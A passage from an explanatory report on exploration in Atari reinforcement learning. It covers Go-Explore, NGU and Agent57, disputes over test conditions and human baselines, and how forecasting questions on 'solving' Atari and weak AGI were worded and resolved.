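| Bowling | 260 | 69 | 160 |
| Centipede | 1,422,628 | 10,166 | 12,017 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 3,282 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

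This answers the charge of a "domain specific hack" much better than anything the team could offer in 2018. One procedure, with no game-specific code, beat the average human on all eleven games. It did so only narrowly on Pitfall, where the search using the old thumbnail had found nothing, and scored about 6% of the 112,000 points available. The evidence still comes only from Atari games, so it doesn't test the commenter's doubts about 3D games.

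In the column of earlier results, Ecoffet and colleagues counted only algorithms that other researchers had tested with sticky actions. This standard is reasonable, but it excludes the agents that learned from human demonstrations. Aytar and colleagues' agent had scored 76,812 on Pitfall with no-op starts, so the 0 in that column does not mean that every earlier agent had failed. The same standard would have excluded the scores in Uber's original announcement. The algorithms listed there also had no saved states, so Irpan's asterisk applies to this table as well.

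Hand-crafted features raised the average score to 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, about 40 times the score without them, and to 102,571 on Pitfall, about 15 times. The Montezuma's Revenge average exceeds the human world record of 1,219,200, which only the best networks had done in 2018. Ecoffet and colleagues had to fix an emulator bug that stopped scores from passing a million. By then, the score on Montezuma's Revenge mainly reflected the time limit of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Without the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points in about 58 hours.

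### Returning without saved states

The 2021 paper also contains the version that Lehman and colleagues had promised in 2018. It never loads a saved state. A single neural network learns to travel to any cell in the archive, and it learns this while the search is still going on. Ecoffet and colleagues call it policy-based Go-Explore, and it works as follows:

1. The program picks a cell from the archive and looks up the best known route to it, stored as a list of cells to pass through.
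2. The network receives the next cell on the list as its goal. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching that cell or any of the following nine, so it may take shortcuts, and a reward of 3 at the end of the route. The game's own points count too.
3. If the agent gets stuck, the program gradually makes its choice of actions more random until it moves on.
4. At the end of the route the agent explores. Half the time it acts at random. Otherwise the network receives new goals, such as a neighbouring cell that nobody has visited yet.
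5. New cells and better routes go into the archive, and the network also trains on its own earlier successes.

Exploring with the network found about four times as many new cells as acting at random. A network that has learned to climb ladders can use that skill in a new room, whereas an agent acting at random climbs each ladder only by luck.

Policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, and its scores were still rising when training stopped. Irpan had written in 2018 that a solution with sticky actions at every stage would need a qualitatively different algorithm, and that it would be worth paying attention to if it also had no control over its starting position. Policy-based Go-Explore appears to meet both conditions. Irpan was also right that the algorithm would have to be different, since the archive is the only large part of the original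 search that was kept unchanged.

The policy-based version of Go-Explore still depends on hand-crafted features, in one respect more than the original did. In the version with saved states, features guide the search, but the finished network sees only the screen. In the policy-based version, the network also receives a goal made up of features such as the room, the position and the keys held. It presumably needs this input in the final test as well, because it cannot act without a goal. On Montezuma's Revenge, training episodes also ended whenever the character died, to get around another fault in the emulator.

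| Version, 2021 | Saved states | Hand-crafted features | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thumbnail | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Features | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Policy-based | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Ecoffet and colleagues answered the objections to saved states and game-specific code with a separate version of Go-Explore for each. They did not test a version that, like RND, used neither.

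### Whether the method spread beyond Atari

Ecoffet and colleagues also claimed more broadly that remembering places, returning to them and then exploring is a powerful approach to learning in general. Their own evidence from outside Atari was a simulated robot arm that puts an object on a shelf. Of 200 training runs, 198 produced a reliable network, while ordinary PPO never earned a reward. But Go-Explore's cells were based on the simulator's internal data, such as whether the gripper was holding the object and how far a door had opened. A real robot would have to infer these facts from its cameras and sensors.

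Later researchers have mostly tried to replace the parts that people had to design. Gallouédec and Dellandréa, whose Latent Go-Explore learns its own representation in place of cells, argue that extracting suitable features by hand is complex and tedious in most real settings. They describe the original as having a strong domain knowledge constraint, which fits the headline scores better than it fits the version that used thumbnails of the screen as cells. Carlson's TopoExplore changes how the program chooses where to return. It looks for gaps enclosed by visited cells and sends the search to the edges of those gaps, giving up on a gap after enough failed attempts. Once it has chosen a cell, it returns there in one of the two original ways, by loading a state or replaying the route.

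*Intelligent Go-Explore* criticises the original Go-Explore for needing hand-designed rules about which states to save, where to explore from and which actions to consider, and calls this infeasible in general. It gives these decisions to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, which can recognise that a key is probably useful without a hand-written rule about keys. This removes the need for new code in each game, but the knowledge now comes from the model's training data, which may well include descriptions of the game.

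*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes Go-Explore's idea of a "promising" state as too vague. Its agent, GLoW, uses a language model to judge each saved state against a summary of everything learned so far, then makes several attempts from the chosen state and compares them. GLoW's test for whether to add a new state to the archive is still specific to the domain.

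Mhammedi and Cohan kept the saved states. For a simulated robot hand and a four-legged robot in a maze, they also saved the random seed, which fixes where the objects or goals are. Huizinga and Ecoffet defended this practice in 2018. It also takes some work for each type of task; for the robot hand, they had to record whether it had already touched the target surface.

Language models can easily return to an earlier point, because a half-written answer is just text that the model can continue from any point, repeatedly. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) uses this to train models on reasoning problems. It first generates complete answers, then finds the places where the model was least certain of the next word and starts new attempts from there. If the model gives one continuation a probability of 97%, there is little to explore at that point, but if it is split evenly between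 two, a new attempt might reach a different result. The critics' complaint about saved states applies less here, because a language model can return to an earlier point on every new problem.

*PyRUA-Dex* (2026) takes a similar approach to two-handed robots in simulation, but its design avoids much of what critics disliked about Go-Explore. Eight coding agents, language models that write and run programs, work on each task in parallel. An agent can save the simulator's state and return to it up to eight times per layout, which lets it retry a difficult stage without repeating the earlier ones. The agents share a memory of what has worked, so each can build on the others' successes. Each agent must then write a program that reproduces what it achieved, and every program that has reached a stage runs without the agent on eight new layouts. A memorised sequence of movements would usually fail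 on these layouts, but it could work in Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms are the same in every game.

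## Agent57 and the claim to have beaten all 57 games

Every version of Go-Explore in the 2021 paper used saved states, hand-crafted features or both. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) had already described a DeepMind agent that needed neither. It was the first agent reported to score above the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. It used no human demonstrations and ran the same algorithm with the same settings on every game, although it trained a separate network for each.

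Agent57's result was close to what the benchmark's designers had asked for, and forecasters later had to decide whether it counted as beating Atari. But people could still dispute the test rules, the human scores and the amount of practice.

### Novelty within one game and over a lifetime

Agent57 extends Never Give Up (NGU), an agent the same team had published shortly before (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020). NGU measures novelty on two timescales so that its exploration bonus, unlike RND's, would not fade as rooms became familiar.

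For the short one, the program keeps a memory of the situations in the current game and empties it when a new game begins. At each step it finds the most similar entries and uses them to estimate how often the agent has been in such a situation. If the estimate is n, the bonus is about 1/√n. Because the memory is emptied, the agent gets the full bonus again for climbing a ladder it has climbed in a thousand earlier games.

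For the long timescale, NGU uses RND's prediction error, e. It compares this with the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of past errors, and multiplies the two kinds of novelty:

α = 1 + (e − μ)/σ

r_int = (1/√n) · min(max(α, 1), 5)

Suppose the current situation resembles four earlier ones from the same game, so 1/√n is 0.5. If the prediction error is average, α is 1 and the bonus stays at 0.5. If the error is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and the bonus rises to 1.5. α can't go above 5 or below 1, and the lower limit keeps the bonus from disappearing as a place becomes familiar over the agent's lifetime.

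NGU judges similarity with a network that learns to guess which action the agent took between two consecutive screens. Anything the agent cannot influence doesn't help the network guess, so the network tends to ignore it. Badia and colleagues tested this in random mazes whose walls changed colour at every step. NGU learned to follow each corridor as far as possible before turning back. An agent with an RND bonus learned to avoid the walls but did not explore, because stepping back and forth already gave it new colour patterns.

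After 35 billion frames, or 18 years of continuous play, NGU averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall. It was the first method to score above zero there without demonstrations, hand-crafted features or control over the emulator's state. It visited 46 rooms in an average game and crossed 14 of them before it found any treasure. A simpler version without the lifetime factor scored higher, at 15,200 points, possibly because RND treats a new room as familiar if it looks like an old one.

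NGU had some task-specific help of the milder kind. Badia and colleagues chose several of its settings by testing on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and Agent57 inherited those settings.

### A family of policies and a bandit

An agent whose exploration bonus never fades will never focus fully on points. NGU avoids this by training 32 policies in a single network, each with its own weight β for the bonus. The weights range from 0.3 for the most exploratory policy to 0 for a policy that plays only for points. The reported scores come from the policy with β = 0, which benefits from what the network learns while the other policies explore.

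NGU gave each policy the same share of practice in every game, whether or not the game required exploration. It scored below the human baseline on six games, including Skiing and Solaris, and did no better than random play on Surround. In Surround, the player has to trap an opponent, which ends the round, so an agent sees more new situations by wandering around instead.

Badia and colleagues made three main changes for Agent57:

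- **Separate networks.** One network estimates future points and another estimates future bonuses, and the agent adds them as Q = Q_ext + β · Q_int. A single network had trouble with two rewards that differ so much in size and frequency. This change alone raised the score on Surround from random to nearly perfect.
- **A bandit.** This is an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the machines are the 32 policies and the payout is the game score. Before each training game, the bandit picks a policy at random half the time. Otherwise it picks the one with the best recent average, with a small addition for policies it has rarely tried. It looks only at the last 160 games because the policies keep changing.
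- **Longer sequences.** The agent learns from stretches of 160 steps instead of 80, which helps it connect an action with its later consequences.

The policies also differ in their discount factors, which go up to 0.9999, compared with a maximum of 0.997 in NGU. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 5% as much as an immediate one at 0.997, but 90% as much at 0.9999. This matters a great deal in Skiing, where the player learns only at the finish how much time the missed gates have added. Training became unstable when the researchers gave an agent the higher discount factor on every game, but the bandit can select it just where it helps. In Skiing, the bandit settled on a high discount factor early in training. In Gravitar, it began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that play for points.

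### The scores and how long they took

The table covers the four games that, according to DeepMind, earlier agents had consistently failed. The world records come from *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019). Both percentages are normalised scores. Skiing scores are negative because they measure time lost.

| Game | Agent57 | Average human | % of human | World record | % of record |
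|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 9,352 | 4,753 | 197% | 1,219,200 | 0.8% |
| Pitfall | 18,756 | 6,464 | 284% | 114,000 | 17% |
| Skiing | −4,203 | −4,337 | 101% | −3,272 | 93% |
| Solaris | 44,200 | 12,327 | 387% | 111,420 | 39% |

Agent57 was the first single method to pass the baseline on all 57 games. It was not the best agent on Montezuma's Revenge, where NGU had averaged 10,400 and the largest RND experiment 10,070.

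Agent57 beat the human score only narrowly on some games. Its lead on Skiing was 134 points, but its six runs varied by about 600 points either way. On Private Eye it averaged 79,716 against a human 69,571, with a spread of nearly 30,000. Each final score is also the highest average reached at any point in training, which favours the agent. If the experiment were repeated, Agent57 could easily beat the human score on 55 or 56 games instead of 57.

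Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or 2.6 years of play. It passed the baseline on the last game, Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or 41 years.

### Test conditions without sticky actions

Ecoffet and colleagues published a preprint on Go-Explore soon afterwards. In a footnote, they wrote that DeepMind had tested Agent57 under "easier, mostly deterministic conditions" that did not meet the field's standards. Agent57's games used random no-op starts but not sticky actions.

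Badia and colleagues did not report how Agent57 scores with sticky actions, but Rainbow, the learner that Ali Taïga and colleagues later used to compare bonuses, provides some evidence. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, with sticky actions, no signal when the player loses a life, and all 18 joystick actions available in every game. Its median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%, a drop almost as large as the difference between DQN and Rainbow. Agent57 already followed the rules on lives and joystick actions, so its score would probably fall less.

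Agent57 is also unlikely to have been replaying memorised moves. Its listed settings include a random action 1% of the time during evaluation, and Salimans and Chen's agent lost almost nine-tenths of its score under the same disturbance. The criticism is fair within limits, but Go-Explore itself had searched for its routes in a fully deterministic emulator. DeepMind used no saved states and Uber's team tested with sticky actions, but neither team did both on all 57 games.

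### Which human?

Toromanoff and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that the usual human baseline represents a beginner. In the median game, the world record beats random play by 44 times as much as the baseline does. They proposed measuring agents against the records and called anything below 1% "failing", which would include Agent57's score on Montezuma's Revenge. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* later applied this kind of scoring to Agent57, NGU and Go-Explore.

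The two papers' tables have 54 games with a world record in common. Agent57's average score beats the record on 15 of them, and its median score is about 39% of the record. Its lowest score is the 0.8% on Montezuma's Revenge. The best agent that Toromanoff and colleagues trained, with far less practice and with sticky actions, had a median of 3.1%.

The records are a harsh standard, however. A record is the highest score anyone has reported, often after hours of play, whereas Agent57's scores are averages over games that ended after 30 minutes at most. Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect of the time limit. Removing it raised their agent's median only from 2.8% to 3.1%, but the number of games on which the agent beat the record rose from one to four. So the limit matters a lot in a few games where the agent rarely dies, but little in most others.

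Badia and colleagues accepted that the human baseline may underestimate what people can do, and treated it as a mark of "reasonable performance". In that sense, the claim to have beaten all 57 games is well supported, but it does not show that Agent57 is superhuman at Atari in general. Badia and colleagues also wrote that their result by no means marked the end of Atari research.

### Mean, median or every game

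Agent57 was the best Atari agent of its time by one measure but not by others. Badia and colleagues compared it with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans using a learned model, and with R2D2, the agent underlying NGU. They also tested a version of R2D2 that used a bandit to choose its discount factor but had no exploration bonus.

| Measure | Agent57 | R2D2 with bandit | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
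| Mean normalised score | 4,766% | 5,462% | 5,662% |
| Median normalised score | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 54 | 51 |

A few enormous scores can greatly raise the mean. MuZero reached 27,469% on Beam Rider, which adds 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games. Reaching human level on all six games where it fell short would have raised its mean by only about 12 points. A team that wants a high mean therefore gains more from working on games like Beam Rider than on Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored zero.

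The median doesn't depend on such extremes, but an agent could fail completely on 28 of the 57 games without lowering it, because the median is the 29th-best score.

Counting the games above the baseline, or capping each game at 100%, has the opposite effect. Once a game is above the baseline, further improvement adds nothing to the result, and it makes sense to train for 78 billion frames to move Skiing from just below the baseline to just above it.

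R2D2 with the bandit outscored Agent57 on 44 of the 57 games, including Skiing and Solaris. It fell below the human baseline on only three, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, all of which are hard-exploration games. Agent57's exploration bonus and the second network that goes with it therefore raised the number of games at or above the baseline from 54 to 57, but probably lowered the scores on many of the rest. This fits what Ali Taïga and colleagues found when they compared bonuses across the whole suite. Whether the bonus is worth using depends on whether a user cares more about average performance or about never failing completely on a game.

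### Forty-one years against two hours

Agent57's 78 billion frames of Skiing amount to some 360,000 hours, or 180,000 times the human tester's two hours of practice.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because people don't start from nothing. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that the games were made for players who already know that ladders are for climbing and skulls should be avoided. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while collecting it lets the player keep flying. Agents tend to shoot the fuel and soon crash. Still, the amount of practice limits what we can infer from a score about new tasks, because few tasks outside a simulator allow decades of trial and error.

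The amount of play needed has fallen quickly. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), also from DeepMind, presents MEME, an agent that passed the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. On Asterix, Agent57 scored 2,778 after a billion frames and 763,477 after 90 billion. MEME scored 861,780 after 200 million. On Beam Rider, though, MEME reached only 51,870 after a billion frames, less than a fifth of Agent57's eventual score.

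The Atari 100K benchmark limits practice to roughly what the human tester had. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) gives the limit as 100,000 actions per game, which is 400,000 frames or just under two hours. Many agents work within this limit by using a world model, a network that learns to predict how the game responds. The agent does most of its practice inside the model, which doesn't count towards the limit. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a normalised score of 110.4% with one model for all the games.

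So AI can now match the human tester with about the same amount of play, but only on average and only on an easier set of games. The 26 games in Atari 100K do not include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall. An overall score of 110.4% can also hide failures on individual games, as MuZero's mean did. Recent papers such as *From Observations to Events* (2026) therefore give several statistics with confidence intervals, including the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below human level. Of these two, only the optimality gap would reveal an agent that fails completely on a few games. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports new best results on both.

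General-purpose models have not replaced specialised training on Atari games. *AtariBench* (2026) compares vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with agents trained separately on each game. The specialised agents came first on 14 of 16 games. Each test lasted only 30 seconds and did not use sticky actions, so it could hardly measure exploration.

### Atari with a real joystick

An emulator helps an agent in ways that a list of banned aids can easily miss. It waits while the agent computes its next move, carries out every command immediately, and can run in hundreds of copies, of which Agent57 used 256. John Carmack, the programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, argued in a 2025 talk that researchers have become too comfortable with such "turn-based" simulations. According to *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), a summary by Amii, the Canadian research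 institute that published the talk, his team had built a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and works a joystick.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Atari benchmark that other laboratories can build for under $1,000. The game runs in the Arcade Learning Environment, which also supplies the reward, but the agent sees it only through a camera pointed at a screen and acts only by moving a physical controller. The game keeps running while the agent chooses an action, and the agent has only one copy to learn from.

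The robot has run for weeks without a mechanical failure. Three weeks of non-stop play produce about 109 million frames, just over a quarter of what MEME needed and 0.14% of what Agent57 needed for Skiing. An algorithm trained on the robot therefore has to learn quickly. Javed and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning algorithms can learn directly on the robot, but they also found that even small differences between the conditions in training and in later use can significantly lower an agent's performance. Sticky actions imitate one such difference, a controller that sometimes responds late, but a real camera and joystick introduce others that no emulator setting covers.

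## Forecasts that had to decide whether Atari was solved

Researchers could keep disagreeing about whether Agent57 had beaten Atari, but a forecast can't be scored until someone decides whether the event has happened. Forecasters faced that decision with a 2016 survey and several questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The answers depended on the wording as well as the agents, because the question writers excluded some kinds of task-specific help and did not mention others.

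### The 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine learning researchers who had published at top conferences. Each answered a random selection of questions, some about when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. One task was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, do it in less than a year. Anyone judging whether a task was feasible therefore had to estimate what a laboratory could do, as well as look at what laboratories had done.

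On 1 April 2020, just after DeepMind announced that Agent57 had passed the human baseline on all 57 games, Grace checked four things to judge whether Atari was solved.

The first was whether Agent57 had outperformed professional testers. For 49 of the games, the baseline appears to come from the tester in the DQN paper, who played without sound and could not pause, save or reload. Each score is an average over about 20 episodes of at most five minutes. Agent57's episodes could last 30 minutes, so if the five-minute limit applied to its baseline, the agent had up to six times as long to collect points. Grace also found higher human scores online and doubted that the testers were top players, but this doesn't affect the answer because the survey question was about testers, not record holders.

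Grace's impression was that Agent57 had no game-specific knowledge under the likely meanings of the term, though she wrote that she did not know the technical details well. Agent57 used no demonstrations or hand-crafted features, which supports her reading. A strict judge could object that the team chose some settings by testing on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, but that standard would disqualify most published work on exploration in Atari games.

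"All Atari games" was harder to judge, because there are hundreds of them. Grace thought respondents probably had the usual set in mind, or at most all games for the Atari 2600. She also argued that success on the usual set suggests success on the rest, because its designers had drawn fifty of the games at random from 123. The random draw supports her argument. If six of the 123 games had been beyond Agent57, a draw of fifty would have included at least one of them about 96% of the time. However, researchers had spent eight years developing methods on the games that were drawn, and a different draw might have led to different methods. Grace considered this and thought any resulting gap was unlikely to take more than another year to close.

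Finally, she asked whether anything else was wrong with the result. She knew of nothing but suggested waiting a few weeks. The Go-Explore team soon objected to the lack of sticky actions. The survey question had no rule about randomness, so the objection is no reason to change the answer.

Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. The median respondent had given it a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. If Grace was right, it became feasible earlier than most respondents expected.

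Those medians come from very few people. AI Impacts asked the question in two forms, which had 19 and 20 responses, and only one form produced a figure for 2021. Both forms gave a 50% chance after ten years, but respondents who named a year for each probability put a 90% chance at 15 years, while those who named a probability for each year gave only 60% at 20 years.

One early arrival is also weak evidence of how well the researchers forecast. Even if their probabilities were accurate, about three of the 32 tasks should become feasible by the dates to which they gave a 10% chance. Grace advised waiting for a few more tasks before drawing conclusions about the researchers' predictions for human-level research or the end of human labour.

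### A score "un-augmented with domain knowledge"

A question about a score looks easier to settle than one about "all Atari games". Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asked for the best score on 14 January 2022 by any machine learning model "un-augmented with domain knowledge". The answer was 43,791, the same average that Ecoffet and colleagues reported for the version of Go-Explore that groups screens by an adaptive thumbnail.

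This version uses no hand-crafted features, so it fits the headline. But it explores by loading saved states in a deterministic emulator, which the headline does not mention. The exclusion of "domain knowledge" kept out Go-Explore's best scores and let state resets through. Other rules would have given very different answers from the work available by early 2021:

| Help that the rule excludes | Best average score left |
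|---|---|
| None | 1,731,645 (Go-Explore with features) |
| Hand-crafted features | 74,500 (Salimans and Chen) |
| Features and demonstrations | 43,791 (Go-Explore with thumbnails) |
| Features, demonstrations and state resets | 11,618 (best earlier algorithm in Ecoffet and colleagues' comparison) |

The highest answer is 149 times the lowest, although every row covers the same game. The second row makes the resolution hard to explain, because a recorded game is not obviously "domain knowledge" as the Go-Explore researchers used the term. Whoever settled the question must have counted demonstrations as domain knowledge or left out Salimans and Chen's agent for some other reason, such as its poor results with sticky actions. They also accepted an average as the "highest score", although the best single game in a set of tests is usually much higher.

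The 42 forecasters expected a higher score, with a median of about 80,900 and the middle half of the forecast running from 46,800 to 379,500. A second question, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), asked for the best score in February 2023. Its 35 forecasters had a median of 1.08 million and gave a 39% chance to a score above 1.5 million. This question also resolved at 43,791.

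The forecasting scale for the second question started at about 43,800, so the record had probably been set before the question opened, and nobody beat it under the rules for two years. Forecasters may have expected faster progress, or some may have overlooked the exclusion, since Go-Explore with hand-crafted features had already passed 1.5 million. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

### Twenty-four rooms in a hundred hours

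A much better-known Metaculus question uses Montezuma's Revenge as part of a test for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the range of mental tasks that people can. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, opened it on 18 January 2020. The text reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person can easily do:

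| Task | Standard | Limits on input and training |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person | Good enough for the Loebner Prize's silver award | None given |
| Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve | 90% correct | None given |
| Mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 75th percentile of students | Images of the pages only, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
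| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn the game and explore all 24 rooms | Visual input and standard controls only, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play |

The system must also be "unified", so developers cannot just join four specialised programs together. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees while playing.

At 60 frames per second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. The one RND run that reached all 24 rooms used about 74 times as many frames. The 100-hour limit was therefore very strict for the algorithms of the time, though generous compared with the human tester's two hours. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) set a limit of under 30 minutes, a quarter of the tester's practice time. In November 2025, its forecasters put the date at 29 April 2026.

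"Visual input and standard controls" rules out hand-crafted features and, on a natural reading, state resets, but it does not clearly rule out demonstrations. It also allows the use of a language model that may have read walkthroughs of the game during training, a kind of help that hardly mattered in 2020. The SAT clause limits how many exams the system may have seen, but the Montezuma's Revenge clause does not limit written guides or practice with similar games before the 100 hours begin.

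### Why the game came to be the last criterion

Language models improved quickly at conversation, common-sense questions and exams, which are mostly text. In a February 2026 post covered by Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game on the list. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated article about a later post, quotes Mollick as adding that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now". The question can be resolved by a confident and credible statement from a system's developers, so a laboratory could try to settle it by training a model for this one game and announcing the result.

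A trader on the play-money site Manifold saw the same obstacle and bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* when it stood at 29%, because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. The market's outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", and another user refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased.

The other three criteria are less settled than they appear in Mollick's list. He names three different models, but the question requires one system to meet every criterion. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and a chatbot that refuses certain requests on principle is easy to tell from a person. The SAT clause may be the hardest to verify, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams,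 and companies rarely disclose their training data. Even so, a more capable model has little trouble with the mathematics, but for years no general-purpose model could reliably play the game.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post from early 2025, argues that the question was already "resolved in spirit". Its author tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer through the screen. Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, so the author had another AI model write a simpler platform game with elements Operator could recognise.

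Operator figured out several parts of the game without help, including a grappling tool that the instructions barely explained. But it got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was moving up. The author told it that it had fallen off, asked why it kept moving left, and finally explained that it should keep pressing "up" until a message appeared. It then finished in 32 seconds.

The test is informative about Operator's weaknesses, since the agent reached the end only after the author told it what it could not see. It is poor evidence that Operator met the criterion, because the author had redesigned the game around the agent and gave it hints during play, and the game had far fewer than 24 rooms to explore. The author acknowledges in the post that the real game's visual and motor demands seemed far beyond Operator's abilities.

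### The headline and the criteria

People who share the forecast usually leave out its four criteria. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, called the estimates concerning and wondered whether they were the "fire alarm" for AGI. Another user asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had described "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

Erich Grunewald replied to Leong's post that the question really forecasts only "these specific resolution criteria", not weak AGI. David Mathers added that the criteria are technical benchmarks that matter little in themselves. People presume that the criteria go together with more important abilities, such as automating labour or scientific research, but the question doesn't require those abilities.

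A company could pass by training one neural network on all four tasks, even if the network was not much good at anything else. Such a network would arguably count as unified, since it would have no separate parts for the different tasks. Conversely, a system could do most office work and still fail because nobody had worked on getting it to play an old video game or impersonate a person. Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" but noted that Metaculus had stronger criteria.

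Some forecasters defend the Atari clause against the charge that it is arbitrary. They consider it the most important of the four because it requires the system to learn something through its own play, while the other three can be passed with knowledge from training. They argue that passing a list without it would be further from general intelligence. This defence is reasonable if the system learns the game within the 100 hours, but weaker if the model already knows the map from a walkthrough.

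The community's median date is hard to interpret because forecasters may have different events in mind. In March 2023, the median was a little over two years away. By October 2025, it had moved to October 2027. The delay could mean that AI progressed more slowly than forecasters expected, or that more of them had noticed the Atari clause.

Metaculus's track record on AI gives little reason for confidence. A reply to Leong compared Metaculus's forecasts on yes-or-no questions using Brier scores, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A year before resolution, the community forecast averaged 0.145 on all questions but 0.254 on those about AI. However, only 13 AI questions had been open that long, and Metaculus's own method of combining forecasts did much better on them, at 0.107.

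### GPT-6 Astra plays through level 3

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, played through level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge, with the game paused while the model reasoned. The person who posted the run doubted whether it met the forecast's detailed criteria.

OpenAI's release of Astra had already prompted broader claims. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. The Metaculus criteria at least let people argue about particular facts.

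The pauses matter because "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play" has two plausible meanings. It may limit the amount of game experience, in which case pauses don't count, or it may require the system to keep up with the game. Suppose a model needs five seconds to choose each action and an action lasts four frames, or a fifteenth of a second. The model gets the full 100 hours of play if only game time counts, but about 80 minutes if thinking time counts too.

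The first meaning seems closer to the text, since "equivalent" would be an odd word if the clock had to run throughout. It also matches how researchers have treated other agents. The usual emulator waits for every agent to choose its next move, so a rule against pausing would disqualify RND and Agent57 as well. But the human tester was not allowed to pause, and a model with unlimited time to think before a jump avoids part of what makes the game hard for people.

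Pausing has become a common way to test slow models on fast games. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes another run, in which a user called CozyBlaze had Astra play the 3D puzzle game Portal, also with pauses for reasoning. Astra finished it without a walkthrough or scripted assistance. Pausing is a mild form of task-specific help, because it gives the model no information about the game and works in any game that software can stop. It would not work for tasks that can't be paused, such as driving a car or catching a ball.

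Room coverage may be a bigger problem than the pauses, because a player can finish the first level without visiting all 24 of its rooms. Playing through level 3 therefore does not show that Astra explored them all. A judge would also need to know how much the model had played before the successful run, whether it received anything besides the picture, and whether it learned the route by playing or from another source. The same system would still have to meet the other three criteria.

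The run is impressive by the definition of "solved" that Lehman and colleagues used in 2018, because Astra got through all three distinct levels. However, we can't tell from one run how often it would succeed again.

Metaculus does not appear to have ruled on the run. Its list of questions showed this one as open in 2026, with an estimate of 3 September 2027, but that estimate may predate the run. According to the text reproduced by Our World in Data, if people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The answer would then be the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote took place much later.

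## Olympiad mathematics: a specialised system, then a general one

Almost eight years passed between the announcement of Go-Explore and the run in which a general-purpose model played through level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge. In olympiad mathematics, general-purpose models passed a specialised system's score after one year. The specialised success may have been an early sign of the general one, or the two may have had little to do with each other.

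The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants attempt six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, three in each of two 4.5-hour sessions. A complete proof earns seven points, so the maximum score is 42. The problems are new every year, so they are held-out tasks for any system whose training ended before the contest.

### Silver-medal level in 2024

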